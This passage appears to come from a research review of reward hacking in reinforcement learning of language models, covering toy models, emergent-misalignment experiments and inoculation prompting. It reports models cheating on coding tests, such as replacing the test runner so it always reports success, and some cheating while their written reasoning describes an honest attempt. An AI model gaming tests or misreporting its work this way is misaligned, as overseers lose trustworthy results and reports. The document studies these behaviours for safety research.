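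This is good news only if the better goal starts ahead and the reward is accurate. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of tasks honestly but can always succeed by cheating. If cheating is rare at the start, the model learns the honest approach first, but with enough training it learns to cheat. When training uses small samples of answers, early luck can also decide which approach gets ahead. Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

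Another toy model gives a reason to expect reward-seeking even when it starts out rare. *Physics of RL* (2026) compares reasoning about the grader with skills specific to each task. On a single task, reasoning about the grader can come to dominate if it starts out more effective or improves faster. With many tasks, it can also improve on each one through practice on the others. In simulations, a more diverse set of tasks could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. But this result assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

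Description length leads to a similar conclusion. If each task needs its own 20-bit rule and the general goal of pursuing reward takes 100 bits to specify, the general goal is shorter than the separate rules once there are more than five tasks. But helping the user is also a general goal, so if the reward is accurate, task diversity gives no reason to expect reward-seeking rather than helping. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a separate motivation for each could be enough.

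### What models learn when they cheat

Coding tasks with flawed tests are the closest real version of the three-goal example. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat on such tasks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then ran RL on tasks where cheating worked. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), the models went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. If that result is general, learning to exploit tests also changes much of a model's behavior outside of tests.

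Replications with open models have found much less misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four models of 7 to 120 billion weights and three ways to cheat. They report that the models usually learned to cheat but became misaligned inconsistently. The 7-billion-weight Olmo model gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but 2.5% of the time on the questions usually used to detect emergent misalignment.

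Some of that misalignment may not come from RL. In two of the four models, training on synthetic documents about cheating raised the misalignment score before RL began. The 7-billion-weight model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where cheating was impossible.

Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which comes close to testing whether a smaller change in behaviour is safer. They report more misalignment without the penalty, but the effect was inconsistent. One 7-billion-weight model had an overall score of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. In some runs with the penalty, the model cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Keeping a model close to its starting point may therefore preserve the appearance of its reasoning more than its behaviour. This evidence comes from only a few runs.

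Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 with RL on a wider variety of coding tasks, without the synthetic documents, and let the models discover on their own how to cheat. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no broad misalignment.

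The models' behaviour looks more like a collection of separate habits than a general pursuit of reward. In one unfamiliar task, a model could find the file that defined the reward and see how to exploit it. It looked only a few times, but succeeded each time. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They caution that longer or more varied training might produce a more general goal.

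Both models were capable of broader misalignment, since they developed it after SFT. One possible explanation is that synthetic documents teach a model to see cheating as a single trait of a malicious character. RL could then strengthen the whole character, whereas a model without that association would only learn the tricks. This fits the persona account and would mean that the same reward can favour different goals, depending on what the starting model associates with the rewarded behaviour.

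Other experiments fall between these results. An o3-mini model from earlier work by Baker and colleagues learned to cheat on coding tests during RL. Wang and colleagues found that it became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a model that did not cheat became less deceptive. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, cheating learned through SFT spread to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models, which is further evidence that the starting model matters.

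### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If the starting model's associations determine how widely a behaviour spreads, changing the context of the training examples should change how widely it spreads. Inoculation prompting changes that context by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested the method on two harmless habits by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect.

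They then fine-tuned models on data that normally causes emergent misalignment, including insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment in ordinary conversations, but the models still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking prompt about writing code, with no mention of anything harmful, did not help.

In a separate study with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote correct solutions more often. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the difference between the training and test prompts can't alone explain the effect.

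### Does a smaller change explain it?

Tan and colleagues suggest that it does. If the prompt already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of a training answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. The SFT loss on that answer then falls from 6.9 to 0.7 before training begins, which leaves much less loss for training to reduce.

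Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Prompts that brought out more of the behaviour in the untrained model tended to prevent it better after training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. But there were clear exceptions. Before training, one base model never cheated with any of the four prompts. After training only on examples of cheating, two of those prompts still led to more correct solutions than the untrained model gave. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that, in experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the traits they describe, perhaps because the models refuse harmful requests.

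These exceptions weaken the explanation but don't rule it out. An instruction could halve the loss on an answer by raising its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, but a researcher who sampled 100 answers would probably still see no cheating. A better test would measure how much each prompt raises the probability of the actual training answers.

Marks and colleagues explain inoculation by what an example implies about the character. Writing insecure code that nobody asked for suggests malice or carelessness, but writing it on request suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. If all three characters in the earlier table would write the code with 90% probability when asked, the example would leave their shares unchanged.

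This overlaps with the idea of a smaller change, but one can hold without the other. A prompt that calls the assistant malicious makes insecure code more likely without making the code innocent, and it still reduces misalignment. Tan and colleagues also found that the same prompt reduced misalignment caused by training on odd but harmless tastes in art and music. They interpret this to mean that the prompt accounts for any malice the model finds in the data, so training is less likely to make the default character malicious.

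Alternatively, the model may learn the unwanted behaviour in full but show it only in response to a trigger. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out misalignment in inoculated models, including prompts they had not used in training. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave on request. If the model has learned both a behaviour and a condition for showing it, the total change may be no smaller than without inoculation, only less visible under ordinary prompts.

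Researchers could better separate these explanations by comparing prompts that raise the probability of the training answers equally but differ in whether they make the behaviour innocent. They would also need to measure the KL divergence from the starting model with and without the inoculation prompt, because a test that uses only ordinary prompts could miss a large change that appears only with a trigger.

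### Inoculation in RL

Both inoculation studies used SFT, and the method may work differently in RL. With SFT, the training answers are the same whatever the prompt asks for. In RL, asking the model to cheat makes it cheat more often, and training then reinforces the cheating that succeeds. The prompt could make the model generalize less from each example of cheating while increasing the number of examples.

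MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prevented broad misalignment in their RL experiments, but the results of the open replication were much less clear. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model with six instructions about cheating. It learned to cheat with all of them, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. Contrary to expectation, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on the two tests that showed the most misalignment.

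Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse. Partway through RL, they began telling the model that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. If cheating against such an instruction is evidence of a bad character, the warning should have made broad misalignment more likely. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, but broad misalignment did not appear. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it. In that case, the warning could not have changed what cheating implied about the character, and the models would not have needed to learn a more general disobedience to earn the reward.
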